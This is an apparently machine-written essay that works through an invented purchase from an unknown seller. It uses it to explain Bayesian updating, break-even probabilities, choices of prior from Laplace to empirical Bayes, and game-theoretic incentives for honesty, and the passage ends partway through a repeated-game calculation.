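# Trusting sellers and strangers: Bayesian and heuristic judgement, and where priors come from

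## A purchase from an unknown seller, worked through

People often have to rely on someone they know almost nothing about. A buyer pays a private seller before the parcel arrives, a bank lends to a new customer, and a farmer bales hay for a new neighbour, hoping for a favour in return. Each has to judge whether the counterparty, the person on the other side of the deal, will behave as hoped. Philosophers ask when such a judgement is justified, psychologists study how people arrive at it, and economists treat it as a choice under risk. Much of this work compares people's judgements with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

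Trust means making yourself vulnerable to someone in the expectation that they will not exploit it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition opens UC San Diego's *Trust* page, add that you accept this vulnerability whether or not you can monitor or control the other person. Most philosophers agree that trust involves vulnerability and relying on the other person to be able and willing to do something. They disagree about whether it matters why the person is willing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* contrasts "risk-assessment" views, on which trusting someone means seeing little risk in relying on them, with views that require the trusted person to have a particular motive, such as goodwill. The philosopher Annette Baier, who started the goodwill tradition, argued that trust can end in betrayal but mere reliance only in disappointment, as when an alarm clock fails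 to ring.

Someone buying a phone can largely ignore that dispute. If the seller posts the phone, it arrives, whether the seller's motive was decency or fear of a bad review. A calculation about a single purchase therefore needs only the probability that the seller will deliver, which makes it a form of risk assessment.

### The seller's request

Suppose a used phone costs £200 and is worth £300 to the buyer if it is genuine. An honest seller sends it, and the buyer comes out £100 ahead. A dishonest seller sends nothing, and the buyer cannot recover the £200. Before the sale, the seller asks the buyer to pay by bank transfer, outside the platform where the phone is advertised. Assume that 60% of dishonest sellers make this request, as do 3% of honest ones, perhaps to save the platform's fee. The buyer can pay by transfer or walk away. These figures are invented, and real sellers do not divide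 neatly into two types.

In a purchase scam, the victim pays in advance for something that never arrives. Banks and payment firms reported 175,809 of these scams in 2025, the most UK Finance has recorded, according to its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. Victims lost £118.1 million, an average of £671 a case. Typically a criminal advertises a car, phone or computer at a low price and persuades the buyer to pay by bank transfer, although many platforms offer a secure way to pay.

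Dishonest sellers are twenty times as likely as honest ones to make the request, but how worried the buyer should be also depends on what share of sellers are dishonest to begin with.

If 2% of sellers on the platform are dishonest, then 10,000 sellers include 200 dishonest ones, of whom 120 ask for a transfer, and 9,800 honest ones, of whom 294 ask. So 294 of the 414 sellers who ask are honest. The request lowers the chance that the seller is honest from 98% to 71%, but most sellers who ask are still honest because honest sellers are so much more common.

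If 5% of sellers are dishonest and everything else stays the same, 300 dishonest sellers and 285 honest ones ask, and the chance that this seller is honest falls to 49%.

### Bayes' rule in two forms

The 2% and the 5% are base rates. A base rate is how common something is in a population, so it changes with the population. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), about 0.9% of Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year, compared with 8.2% of those aged 75 or over.

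A buyer who knows nothing else about a seller can use the base rate as a prior, the probability given to a claim before the evidence at hand is considered. With 2% of sellers dishonest, the prior probability that this one is honest is 98%. The posterior is the probability after that evidence has been taken into account, here 71%. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. In its probability form, with the upright bar read as "given", it runs:

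P(honest | asks) = P(honest) × P(asks | honest) / [P(honest) × P(asks | honest) + P(dishonest) × P(asks | dishonest)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all sellers who are honest and ask. The bottom adds the share who are dishonest and ask, so it covers everyone who asks. With the invented figures, the fraction is 0.98 × 0.03 / (0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.60) = 0.0294 / 0.0414, or 0.71. This is the same calculation as the headcount, with each count divided by 10,000.

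The rule is easier to use in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 98% chance of honesty is odds of 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. Evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that the seller is honest, the request has a likelihood ratio of 3% over 60%, or 1/20. Then:

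posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing the odds of 49 to 1 by 20 gives 2.45 to 1, which is again a probability of 71%. If 5% of sellers are dishonest, the prior odds of 19 to 1 fall to 0.95 to 1, a little worse than even.

The same arithmetic applies when doctors screen for a disease. The prior is the prevalence of the disease, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. The seller's request is a fairly good test for dishonesty, with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 3%, but in the 2% market most sellers who make the request are honest.

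The odds form also separates disagreement about prior beliefs from disagreement about the evidence. One buyer may think that 2% of sellers cheat and another that 5% do, while both accept that cheats are twenty times as likely to ask for a transfer. If a seller asks for one, the buyers' estimates of the probability that the seller is a cheat will differ by 22 percentage points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when people agree on how well each hypothesis predicts the data, Bayes' rule lets them trace any remaining disagreement to their prior beliefs.

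### From a probability to a purchase

Whether a 71% chance of honesty is good enough depends on what the buyer has at stake. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from the early 1980s, compared deciding to trust with placing a bet. The person who trusts puts something at another's disposal, gains if the other proves trustworthy, and loses if not.

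Call the gain G, the loss L and the probability of honest dealing p. Paying brings G with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, so its average result is

p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, that is, greater than L − p × L. Adding p × L to both sides gives p × (G + L) > L, and so

p > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of honest dealing above which the buyer gains on average by trusting. For the phone it is 200 / (100 + 200), or about 67%. Coleman stated the same condition in odds, with trust worthwhile if p / (1 − p) exceeds L / G. Here L / G is 2, so the buyer needs odds of honesty better than 2 to 1.

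| Share of sellers who are dishonest | Chance that one who asks is honest | Break-even probability | Average result of paying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71% | 67% | gain of £13 | Pay |
| 5% | 49% | 67% | loss of £54 | Walk away |

The choice therefore differs between the two rows, although the phone, the price and the seller's request are the same. With a likelihood ratio of 1/20, the tipping point is prior odds of 40 to 1, or one dishonest seller in 41 (about 2.4%). A buyer should pay if they estimate the share of cheats at 2%, but not if they estimate it at 2.5%. Few buyers could tell which figure is closer to the true share.

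Coleman noticed that of the three quantities in the bet, the probability is often the least known. In one of his examples, a manager at the London merchant bank Hambros took a call on a Friday afternoon from a Norwegian shipowner who needed £200,000 within half an hour, and arranged the payment in minutes with no contract. The manager knew exactly how much the bank could lose. The gain, future business from the shipowner, was vaguer, and he called the question of whether the man would repay "the banker's usual gamble". If the deal had been worth £2,000 to the bank, the break-even probability of repayment would have been 99%. Coleman also explained that information is useful in such a case because it moves the estimate away from the critical point, in either direction, so that the decision is no longer close. The phone buyer at 71%, just above a threshold of 67%, therefore has good reason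 to look for more.

The 67% threshold assumes that the buyer is indifferent to risk, caring only about the average result, and that the £200 is lost for good. The second assumption is often false in Britain. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Groundbreaking new protections for victims of APP scams start today* (2024) explains that, since 7 October 2024, payment firms must refund most victims who were tricked into a transfer between UK accounts, up to £85,000. A firm may hold back an excess of up to £100, and it may refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning. If the buyer could count on a refund less the full £100, L would fall to £100 and the break-even probability to 50%, which would put the buyer in the 5% market almost exactly at break-even. UK Finance reports that victims of purchase scams got back 78% of their losses in 2025. A buyer who expected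 the same share would expect to lose only £44 to a dishonest seller, and would break even at a 31% chance of honesty. That is probably too optimistic, because the figure excludes frauds that nobody reported to a bank. Refunds pass the loss to the payment firms but do not make the seller any more likely to be honest.

### A rule instead of a sum

Most buyers do none of this. They may follow a rule such as "never pay off the platform" and walk away as soon as the seller mentions a bank transfer. Such a rule is a heuristic, a simple way to make a judgement using only part of the available information. A buyer who follows it doesn't need to consider the price, the value of the phone or the share of dishonest sellers.

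Platforms and anti-fraud campaigns both recommend something close to this. eBay forbids buyers and sellers to take a sale off the site, warns that such offers carry a risk of fraud, and withdraws its Money Back Guarantee from anyone who accepts one. It also has a commercial motive, and admits that it wants to take part in the transactions it makes possible. The British campaign Take Five has no such motive, and its page *Purchase scams* similarly advises buyers to use the marketplace's secure payment method and avoid bank transfers.

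In the invented example, the rule-follower refuses in both markets. Refusing gives up an average gain of £13 if 2% of sellers are dishonest, and avoids an average loss of £54 if 5% are. For a buyer who cannot tell which market this is, the rule seems reasonable. It still depends on background knowledge, because somebody first had to notice that cheats ask for transfers far more often than honest sellers do.

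### The same decision in a laboratory

Economists study trust between strangers with an experiment that simplifies the purchase. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the version that most later researchers copied, usually called the trust game or investment game. In the rules given on EconPort's teaching page *Investment Game*, two players who do not know each other start with $10 each. The first may send any part of their $10 to the second, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The second player then decides how much to return, if any.

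If the first player sends all $10, the second holds $40. If the second then returns $15, they finish with $15 and $25, both more than they started with. If the second returns nothing, the first player has lost everything. A first player who expects one of these two outcomes stands to gain $5 or lose $10, so the break-even probability of getting $15 back is 67%, the same as for the phone. Berg and her colleagues designed the game to exclude reputation, binding contracts and the threat of punishment, so the first player has none of the usual protections. A second player who cared only about money would keep everything, and a first player who foresaw this would send nothing. In the original experiment, 55 of the 60 first players sent something.

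### Two open questions

The phone buyer's choice depended on whether 2% or 5% of sellers are dishonest, and the example gives no source for either number. Fraud statistics don't settle the question, because a base rate requires counts of both scams and honest sales, and UK Finance counts only the scams. Even with complete records, someone would have to decide whether to group this seller with all sellers on the site, with sellers of phones, or with accounts opened last week. The psychologist Craig McKenzie, in a chapter for the *Handbook of Cognition*, notes that any case belongs to indefinitely many such groups and that their base rates may differ considerably. Perhaps a buyer could instead derive a starting probability from first principles, by reasoning about what a seller has to gain from cheating or about what to believe in complete ignorance. Or perhaps every sensible prior depends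 at some point on background information about how people have behaved.

The other question is whether people reason as Bayes' rule requires. They could do so without multiplying odds in their heads, as long as their judgements moved in the right direction by about the right amount. Psychologists have argued over this since the 1960s. In *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2018), the economist Daniel Benjamin reviews the experiments and concludes that people tend to give too little weight to both their priors and new evidence.

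## Setting a prior with no information about the seller

Eighteenth-century mathematicians had a rule for setting a starting probability that doesn't require fraud figures. If you have no reason to think one possibility is more likely than another, you give them all the same probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes later named this the principle of indifference. It works for an ordinary die because nobody has a reason to favour one face, so each face gets 1/6.

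### Splitting the possibilities

If we know nothing about a seller and give each category equal probability, the prior probability of honesty is 1/2 when the categories are honest and dishonest, but 1/3 when they are honest, careless and fraudulent.

The phone buyer breaks even if the probability that the seller is honest is 2/3, and can arrive at that figure without any information about the seller. Suppose the buyer lists honest private sellers, honest dealers and cheats, and treats the three kinds as equally likely. Two of the three are honest, so the probability of honesty is 2/3. Adding honest people selling an unwanted present raises it to 3/4, which makes buying look like a good bet. A more pessimistic buyer who listed several kinds of fraud would not buy.

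Keynes collected examples in which treating unknown possibilities as equally likely leads to a contradiction. In one, someone who knows nothing about the populations of countries should think a man as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. The man is then twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if the British Isles count as a single place, the two chances are equal.

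Some lists of alternatives are better than others, but choosing a good one takes knowledge. The six faces of a die make a good list because a die is very nearly a perfect cube, which is a fact about dice. In the nineteenth century, the German philosopher Johannes von Kries and others therefore restricted the principle to cases where we know something about the alternatives and our knowledge is evenly balanced between them. According to Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace already held this position, although critics usually blame him for the cruder version. A buyer who knows nothing about sellers cannot get a prior from the restricted principle.

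### Laplace's rule of succession

A more ambitious use of the principle starts one step further back. Suppose each seller has a rate of good service, the share of their sales that go well in the long run. The buyer doesn't know this rate, so they treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then look at the seller's record. If s of the seller's n past sales went well, the probability that the next one will go well is

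(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a seller's next sale will be good. The estimate is 1/2 for a seller with no record, 2/3 after one good sale, and 10/11 after nine good sales out of nine.

The proof usually takes some calculus, but *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a page on the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives a shorter one based on a billiard table that Thomas Bayes imagined. Suppose you roll a ball, and the place where it stops stands for the unknown rate. You then roll five more, and two stop to the left of the first ball and three to the right. The six balls leave seven gaps, counting the two ends, and the next ball is equally likely to land in any of them. Three of the gaps lie to the left of the first ball, so the probability that the next ball lands on that side is 3/7, which is (2 + 1) / (5 + 2).

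Bayes had proved at least some of this by 1749, and his friend Richard Price published it in 1764, after Bayes's death. Price meant it partly as an answer to David Hume, who had asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Laplace found the method independently in 1774 and applied the rule to the sunrise forty years later. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years long, he counted 1,826,213 sunrises without a failure and put the odds on another at 1,826,214 to 1.

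Zabell thinks Laplace has perhaps been ridiculed more for this sentence than for any other. The logician John Venn found the rule hard to take seriously, and objected that a long run of an event can be a reason to expect it to stop. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, the philosopher of science John Norton applies the rule to waking up in the morning. Mortality tables put the chance that a man of 20 will not wake tomorrow at about 1 in 311,000, and the chance for a woman of 100 at about 1 in 1,000. The rule uses only the number of mornings each has already woken up, so it wrongly gives the man the higher risk, about 1 in 7,300 compared with about 1 in 36,500 for the woman.

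Keynes called Laplace's rule of succession part of the "alchemy of logic" and joked that people had used it to prove the existence of God from total ignorance. His serious objection was that it can give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. Suppose the only parcel a seller has ever sent contained a brick. Kettles have turned up zero times in one trial, so the rule gives a probability of 1/3 that the next parcel contains a kettle. It also gives 1/3 for a hat, a candle and a pair of shoes. If no parcel contains more than one of these things, the four probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 4/3.

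Laplace's critics tended to leave out his next sentence, which said that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates days and seasons. Price had also warned that his calculations assumed total ignorance of nature. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who popularised Laplace's work, described the rule's probabilities as "merely minima" which other knowledge could raise. This defence works for the sunrise but not for the woman of 100, because in her case other knowledge should lower the figure.

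In 1924 the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson derived a version of Laplace's rule of succession for any number of outcomes. If there are t kinds of outcome, and one of them has happened m times in M trials, its probability next time is (m + 1) / (M + t). The probabilities add up to 1 for any t, but the buyer has to choose t, so the answer depends on how they list the outcomes. After one good sale, a buyer who divides sales into good and bad puts the chance of another good one at 2/3, while a buyer who divides them into good, late and fraudulent puts it at 1/2.

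A worse ambiguity is that the principle of indifference doesn't specify which outcomes to treat as equally likely. Suppose a seller makes ten sales. If you treat each possible number of good sales, from 0 to 10, as equally likely, you get Laplace's rule. But you could instead treat each of the 1,024 possible sequences of good and bad sales as equally likely. Then after nine good sales in a row, the chance of a tenth is still exactly 1/2, because the two sequences that fit the record, one ending in a good sale and the other in a bad one, were equally likely from the start. A buyer who reasons this way can never learn anything about a seller from past sales. That is a good reason to reject this approach, but it depends on a belief that records are informative, which indifference alone doesn't justify. Keynes, following the American philosopher Charles Peirce, thought that treating sequences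 as equally likely was the only consistent way to apply the principle.

### Imagined sales

Statisticians usually handle all this with a beta prior, a prior over the seller's rate of good service that acts like a stock of imagined past sales. Beta(a, b) stands for a imagined good sales and b imagined bad ones. You add them to the real record, so the expected rate after s good sales out of n is

(s + a) / (n + a + b)

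The uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1), and setting a = b = 1 gives Laplace's rule.

Two other priors can also be said to express ignorance. Harold Jeffreys looked for a prior that would lead to the same conclusions whether you measured the unknown quantity as a rate, as odds or on some other scale. For a rate, that prior is Beta(½, ½). J. B. S. Haldane's prior is Beta(0, 0), which includes no imagined sales. Its total is infinite, so it isn't strictly a probability distribution, but updating it gives one once the record contains both a good sale and a bad one. The last row of the table shows a prior that uses information about the market, where 95% of sales go well.

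| Prior | Expected rate with no record | After one good sale | After 90 good sales in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% | 89.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 75% | 89.6% |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | undefined | 100% | 90.0% |
| Informed, Beta(19, 1) | 95% | 95.2% | 90.8% |

The choice of prior barely matters after a hundred sales, but after one good sale it can determine whether a buyer should buy the phone, since break-even is 67%. A buyer with the uniform prior is exactly at break-even, one with Jeffreys's prior should buy, and one with Haldane's prior should be certain of the seller. Arbital attributes the variation to different views of what should count as uninformative. Johnson also found that a weaker assumption than his first leads to the formula (m + k) / (M + kt), where k can be any positive number. The uniform prior has k = 1 and Jeffreys's has k = ½, and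 the assumption favours neither.

The value of k controls how quickly the buyer changes their mind. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Probability Theory* (2003), uses the example of someone who examines a penny carefully and concludes it is an honest coin. A few tails in a row will hardly change their estimate for the next toss. An unknown seller might also start at 1/2, so that number alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, but a few bad sales ought to change the estimate for the seller a great deal. The number of imagined tosses should therefore be enormous for the penny and small for the seller.

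### Two resellers

The mathematician John D. Cook wanted to buy a used book on Amazon and found three resellers offering it at about the same price. One had 94% positive ratings from 85,193 reviews, another had 98% from 20,785, and the third had 99% from 840. To explain how to choose between them, he used a simpler case, asking which of two made-up resellers is more likely to give good service. Reseller A has 90 good reviews out of 100, and Reseller B has two reviews, both good.

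B has the better average, but there is far more evidence about A. Cook started both at Beta(1, 1). Adding the reviews gives Beta(91, 11) for A and Beta(3, 1) for B, with expected rates of 91/102, or 89%, and 3/4, or 75%. He also worked out the probability that A's true rate is higher than B's, which is 0.713. In this case you can check it by hand. Under Beta(3, 1), the probability that B's rate is below some value x is x³, so the probability that A is better is the average of x³ over the possible values of A's rate:

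91/102 × 92/103 × 93/104 = 0.713

So A looks like the better choice, with the lower average rating.

If the buyer knows that about 95% of sales in this market go well, they can use Beta(19, 1) as the prior, which amounts to 20 imagined sales, one of them bad. A's expected rate becomes (90 + 19) / (100 + 20) = 109/120, or 91%, and B's becomes (2 + 19) / (2 + 20) = 21/22, or 95%. The probability that A is the better seller falls from 71% to about 16%.

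The reversal holds however many imagined sales the buyer adds, not just 20. In a market where 95% of sales go well, A's expected rate always lies between its own 90% and the market's 95%, while B's lies between 95% and 100%. A fails customers twice as often as the average seller, so the hundred reviews that made it look safe are now good evidence that it is worse than most. But in a market where the typical seller disappoints half their customers, 90% is an excellent record and two good reviews could easily be luck.

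Some of Cook's readers objected to the uniform prior for this reason. One of them, a regular on eBay and Amazon since 1998, guessed that new sellers give good service about 90% of the time. Cook replied that he had chosen the uniform prior to keep the example simple. He had already used basketball to show that background knowledge can matter. Someone who has scored 80 of their last 100 free throws is a better bet than someone who has scored two out of two. But if he knew that both were professionals, he would start from the average for professionals, and that could change the bet. For his three real booksellers, the prior made almost no difference. Even the one with 840 reviews had an uncertainty of only about 0.3 percentage points, so the bookseller with the highest average was also the best choice.

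### Taking the prior from the other sellers

A single buyer has to guess whether the rate of honest dealing in a market is 50% or 95%, but the platform can estimate it from its records on every seller. In the method statisticians call empirical Bayes, the platform uses all sellers' records to set the prior, then updates it for each seller using that seller's own record.

Goldberg, in *A Case Study in Empirical Bayes*, applied the method to eBay's search results. He wanted to rank listings by popularity, measured as sales (S) divided by impressions (I), the number of times eBay displayed the listing. Suppose a typical listing sells once per 100 impressions, and a new one happens to sell on its third. Its ratio is 1/3, which makes it look like a sensation. Goldberg replaced S/I with

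(S + α) / (I + γ)

With no data, this estimate equals α/γ, the same default for every listing. As impressions accumulate, it moves towards the listing's own ratio. If α were 1 and γ were 100, the lucky listing would score 2/103, or 1.9%, instead of 33%. This is the beta formula again, where α is the number of imagined successes and γ is the number of imagined trials, so γ = α + β for a Beta(α, β) prior.

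To choose α and γ, Goldberg first tried the simplest assumption, that every listing has the same chance of selling each time someone sees it. A simulation on that basis left 21% of listings with no sales, but in eBay's data 47% had none. Since listings evidently differ, he assumed that each has its own hidden rate, drawn from a beta distribution that all of them share. His program searched for the values of α and β that make the observed sales and impressions most probable. He warns against fitting a beta curve directly to the raw ratios of sales to impressions, because many of them are exactly zero when a listing has had few impressions, while the hidden rates are never exactly zero.

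He notes that the method works for any ratio of counts, so a platform could apply it to good sales out of total sales, as long as the reviews record them accurately. The data would determine both the average rate and how many imagined sales to add. Suppose the average rate is 95%. If sellers are all much alike, the fitted prior might be Beta(190, 10), and reseller A's 90 out of 100 would become an expected rate of 93%, because A has probably been a bit unlucky. If sellers vary widely, the prior might be Beta(1.9, 0.1), and A's expected rate would be 90%, almost exactly its rate in the reviews.

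Empirical Bayes leaves some choices to the analyst. Goldberg admits that he picked the beta distribution because it makes the calculation easy. He also suggests fitting separate priors for cheap, medium and expensive items, since price has a big effect on sales, so the analyst also has to choose which population to estimate from. But this prior comes from past records, and a buyer who got it wrong could find out.

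### Whether ignorance has a probability

Norton thinks it is a mistake to ask for a prior when there are no facts to base it on. He defends a "material" theory of induction, on which there is no general rule for reasoning from evidence, and a good inference is always good because of some fact about its subject. Bayesians usually supply probabilities by default, but Norton holds that nobody is entitled to a probability until background facts warrant one. If we know only that there have been 1,826,213 successes of an unspecified kind, he thinks we cannot say whether the next trial will succeed.

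In his view, the numbers that look neutral are substantial claims. A probability of 1/2 means, roughly, that you should expect success half the time in situations like this one. The uniform prior is a stronger claim, because it makes a success rate between 0 and 10% as probable as one between 50% and 60%. Applied to sellers, it implies a one-in-ten chance that this seller lets down more than nine customers in ten, and a 95% chance that they fall short of a 95% record. You would want data before accepting those claims about a real marketplace.

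Norton does describe a case in which Laplace's rule is correct. An urn contains a huge number of biased coins, with every possible bias equally common. You draw one at random and toss it. The uniform prior accurately describes this urn, so the rule follows. The equivalent for a buyer would be a marketplace, probably a short-lived one, with equal numbers of sellers at every delivery rate from 0% to 100%.

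Objective Bayesians, most famously Jaynes, would say that Norton has misunderstood what a prior is for. They think a probability describes a state of information, not a frequency in the world. Two people with the same information should assign the same probability, and if their information does not distinguish between two possibilities, a probability of 1/2 for each describes it accurately. The statistician William Briggs makes a related defence in *Laplace Was Right*. He argues that the rule of succession is a valid deduction from its premises, and that the error was to apply those premises to the sun, about which we know much more.

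Briggs seems right about the mathematics, and Norton agrees that the rule is an unobjectionable theorem. The difficulty comes when the buyer acts on the result. Whether paying £200 at a supposed 1/2 chance of honesty turns out well on average depends on how many sellers are honest, and the buyer's state of mind is no guide to that. Jaynes's approach also leaves open how to describe the buyer's information, the same problem that arose with the lists. Keynes took a middle position. Broad (1922), reviewing his work, explained that Keynes thought probabilities have numerical values only in the fairly rare cases where the possibilities divide into equally probable alternatives, as in games of chance.

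*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton, reports that the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Richard Dawid attack his theory where people seem to reason well with no knowledge of local facts. If an unmarked button rang a bell on each of forty presses, most people would expect a bell on the forty-first and would think it odd to answer "we cannot say". Norton could reply that you know a good deal about buttons, such as that people install them to do the same thing every time. Examples in which the person really knows nothing are surprisingly hard to construct, which helps Norton but also makes the disagreement less important in practice.

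A buyer could try to avoid picking one prior by using a whole set of them, as some philosophers do to represent ignorance. Norton shows that if the set includes every possible prior, the buyer never learns anything. After a hundred good sales out of a hundred, the uniform prior gives a 99% probability that the next sale will be good. But the set also contains Beta(1, 1,000,000), which gives about 0.01%, and other priors that give even less. Whatever the record, the set allows any probability between 0 and 1 for the next sale. To get an answer, the buyer needs a reason to exclude some priors.

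Shoppers on an established platform have some relevant information even when they know nothing about the seller. They know that the site has been running for years and that friends have bought things there without trouble, which is enough to make the uniform prior a poor choice. An objective Bayesian would insist on including this information, and Norton, in an earlier paper, recommended controlling the risk in any such inference by learning more facts.

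### When the record outweighs the prior

The standard Bayesian answer to worries about priors is that enough evidence makes them irrelevant. A buyer with the uniform prior and a buyer with Beta(19, 1) start 45 percentage points apart on a seller with no record. If the seller then completes 33 good sales in a row, the buyers' expected rates are within one point of each other, at 97% and 98%. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a general result of this kind in the 1930s. It applies if you regard a seller's sales as interchangeable, meaning that only the numbers of good and bad sales matter to you, not their order. Zabell explains that, for almost any prior, a long enough record will then bring your expectation for future sales close to the observed rate.

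One exception is a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise because Bayes' rule only multiplies the prior. A buyer who is certain that no stranger is honest will explain away any number of good parcels. The uniform prior also gives zero probability to a rate of exactly 100%, because it spreads probability over infinitely many rates. This has an effect even over a limited number of sales. If a seller's first 20 sales all go well, the uniform prior gives only a 21/101, or 21%, chance that the first 100 all go well. Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch pointed out in 1919 that the remedy is to set aside some probability for "always" and "never" at the start, which seems sensible for a market that contains outright thieves.

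De Finetti's result also requires the sales to be interchangeable. A thief might sell thirty phone cases honestly in order to cheat on an expensive phone. His record would be perfect, but the phone's buyer would be wrong to treat that sale as just like the others. Norton objects that theorems like de Finetti's hold only in contrived conditions that real reasoning seldom meets. He is writing about scientific inference, and his objection is weaker for an ordinary shop with thousands of similar sales.

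The most common exception is a short record. For a seller who joined yesterday, s and n are both zero, so the formula gives the prior mean, which is 50% for Beta(1, 1) and 95% for Beta(19, 1).

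## Inferring honesty from the seller's incentives

A seller who joined the site yesterday has no record, but the buyer can still consider what that seller could gain by cheating. Economists often start with these incentives, assuming that the seller is rational and self-interested and working out what such a person would do. This approach seems to remove the need for fraud statistics.

### A seller with one sale to make

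Suppose the buyer would have to pay for the £200 phone by bank transfer and will never deal with the seller again, and that no refund, court or review will affect the seller. Once the money arrives, the seller can post the phone or keep both the phone and the money, and someone who cares only about money will keep both. The buyer can predict this, so doesn't pay.

Game theorists call this way of reasoning, from the last decision back to the first, backward induction. It implies that the buyer should ignore the seller's promise to post the phone, because keeping it would cost the seller money once the buyer has paid. Both then end up worse off than they would after an honest sale.

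The argument sets the prior probability that a one-off seller is honest at zero, which is extreme because no evidence can then raise it. It also fits badly with how people behave, since nearly all first players in the original trust game sent money, and many second players in such experiments return some.

This inference rests on a weak premise, that the seller cares only about money. *A theory of social capital and trust* (Dupont and Karpoff, 2025) models sellers who also suffer when they cheat, through guilt, shame or the disapproval of people around them. Such a seller delivers if the suffering would outweigh the gain from cheating, even where no court or repeat customer could punish them. The theory explains why some strangers deliver, but it doesn't give the proportion who do. Because a buyer cannot see how much guilt a particular seller would feel, each buyer in the model still needs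 to estimate the probability that the seller will be honest and compare it with the break-even probability.

### Sellers who want to sell again

A seller who expects more business could lose it by cheating. Suppose a dealer buys good used phones for £190 and sells them for £200, making £10 on each. Sending a faulty phone that cost £40 would add £150 to the profit on that sale. Suppose also that buyers keep buying as long as every phone has been good, and stop permanently after a bad one.

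Call the margin m and the extra gain from cheating g. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the dealer gives to the next sale compared with the present one. It is low if the dealer is impatient or likely to close down soon. The next honest sale is worth d × m to the dealer today, the one after that d² × m, and so on, and these add up to m × d / (1 − d). Cheating brings in g now and forfeits all of it, so honesty pays if

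m × d / (1 − d) ≥ g

Solving for d gives d ≥ g / (g + m). For the phone dealer that is 150/160, or about 0.94. Raub's *Rational Models* (2017) derives the same condition, treating d as the probability that another sale will follow the present one. The dealer can then expect d / (1 − d) further sales. Cheating gains as much as 15 honest sales, so the dealer must expect at least 15 more for honesty to be as profitable.

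A dealer with a one-in-ten chance of closing after each sale has a d of 0.9 and can expect nine more sales, worth £90. Cheating on a phone gains £150, so that dealer will cheat. The same dealer could be reliable when selling phone cases, with a margin of £2 and only £5 to gain by sending a bad one, because honesty then requires a d of just 0.71. If the dealer listed a single phone among the cases, cheating on it would still gain £150, while the future trade in cases would be worth only £18. A thief who sells thirty cases honestly before cheating has the same incentive.

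Raub explains that the condition is unchanged if each buyer deals with the seller only once but knows how all the earlier sales went, because future buyers can refuse to deal with a seller who cheated an earlier buyer. If a good reputation lets the seller charge more, that also helps, because it raises m.

Meeting the condition makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it. If buyers expect the dealer to cheat, they stay away. The dealer then has no future sales to protect and may as well cheat anyone who does buy. Expecting the dealer to cheat is as consistent with self-interest as expecting honesty, so the dealer's incentive depends partly on what buyers already believe.

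To use the condition, a buyer also needs values for m, g and d. The buyer can estimate g roughly from the price, and someone who knows the trade might guess m. The weight d depends on whether the seller intends to be in business next month, and a fraudster would lie about that. A lease and ten years of trading are evidence that a shop plans to stay, but an account opened yesterday gives the buyer no such evidence.

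### When both sides know which sale is the last

The repeat-trade condition assumes that there is always some chance of another sale. Suppose instead that a buyer and a dealer both know they will trade exactly 20 times. On the 20th sale the dealer has no future business to protect and would cheat, so the buyer refuses to buy. That leaves the dealer with nothing to protect on the 19th sale either, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier sale, however large the known number of sales.

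Few people would refuse the first of 20,000 profitable trades on these grounds, and game theorists have looked for the faulty assumption. One candidate is that both sides know the number of rounds, know that the other knows it, and so on without limit. The unravelling requires this common knowledge, and *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from it is enough to make cooperation possible.

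Another candidate is each side's certainty that the other is selfish. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied a repeated game in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or cheat, and each does better in any single round by cheating, whatever the other does. They supposed that one player allows a small chance that the other follows tit for tat, a fixed rule of cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. A selfish player then has a reason to imitate the rule, because the first unprovoked cheat would reveal that they are selfish, and both would cheat from then on.

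Their main result is that the number of rounds with any cheating has an upper limit that depends on the chance of facing a tit-for-tat player but not on the length of the game. Suppose each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual cheating, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 1. If the chance of facing a tit-for-tat player is 1%, their formula implies that a selfish player imitates tit for tat until about 700 rounds remain, which is more than 90% of a 10,000-round game. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so imitation could last much longer.

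The arithmetic is simpler when only the seller can cheat. Suppose some sellers are incorruptible and always deliver, while the rest care only about money. The phone buyer breaks even at a 2/3 chance of delivery, so if only one sale remains, the buyer needs at least a 2/3 chance that the seller is incorruptible.

If two sales remain, 4/9 is enough. A selfish seller can deliver the first phone two times in five, which makes the buyer's overall chance of getting it

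4/9 + 5/9 × 2/5 = 2/3

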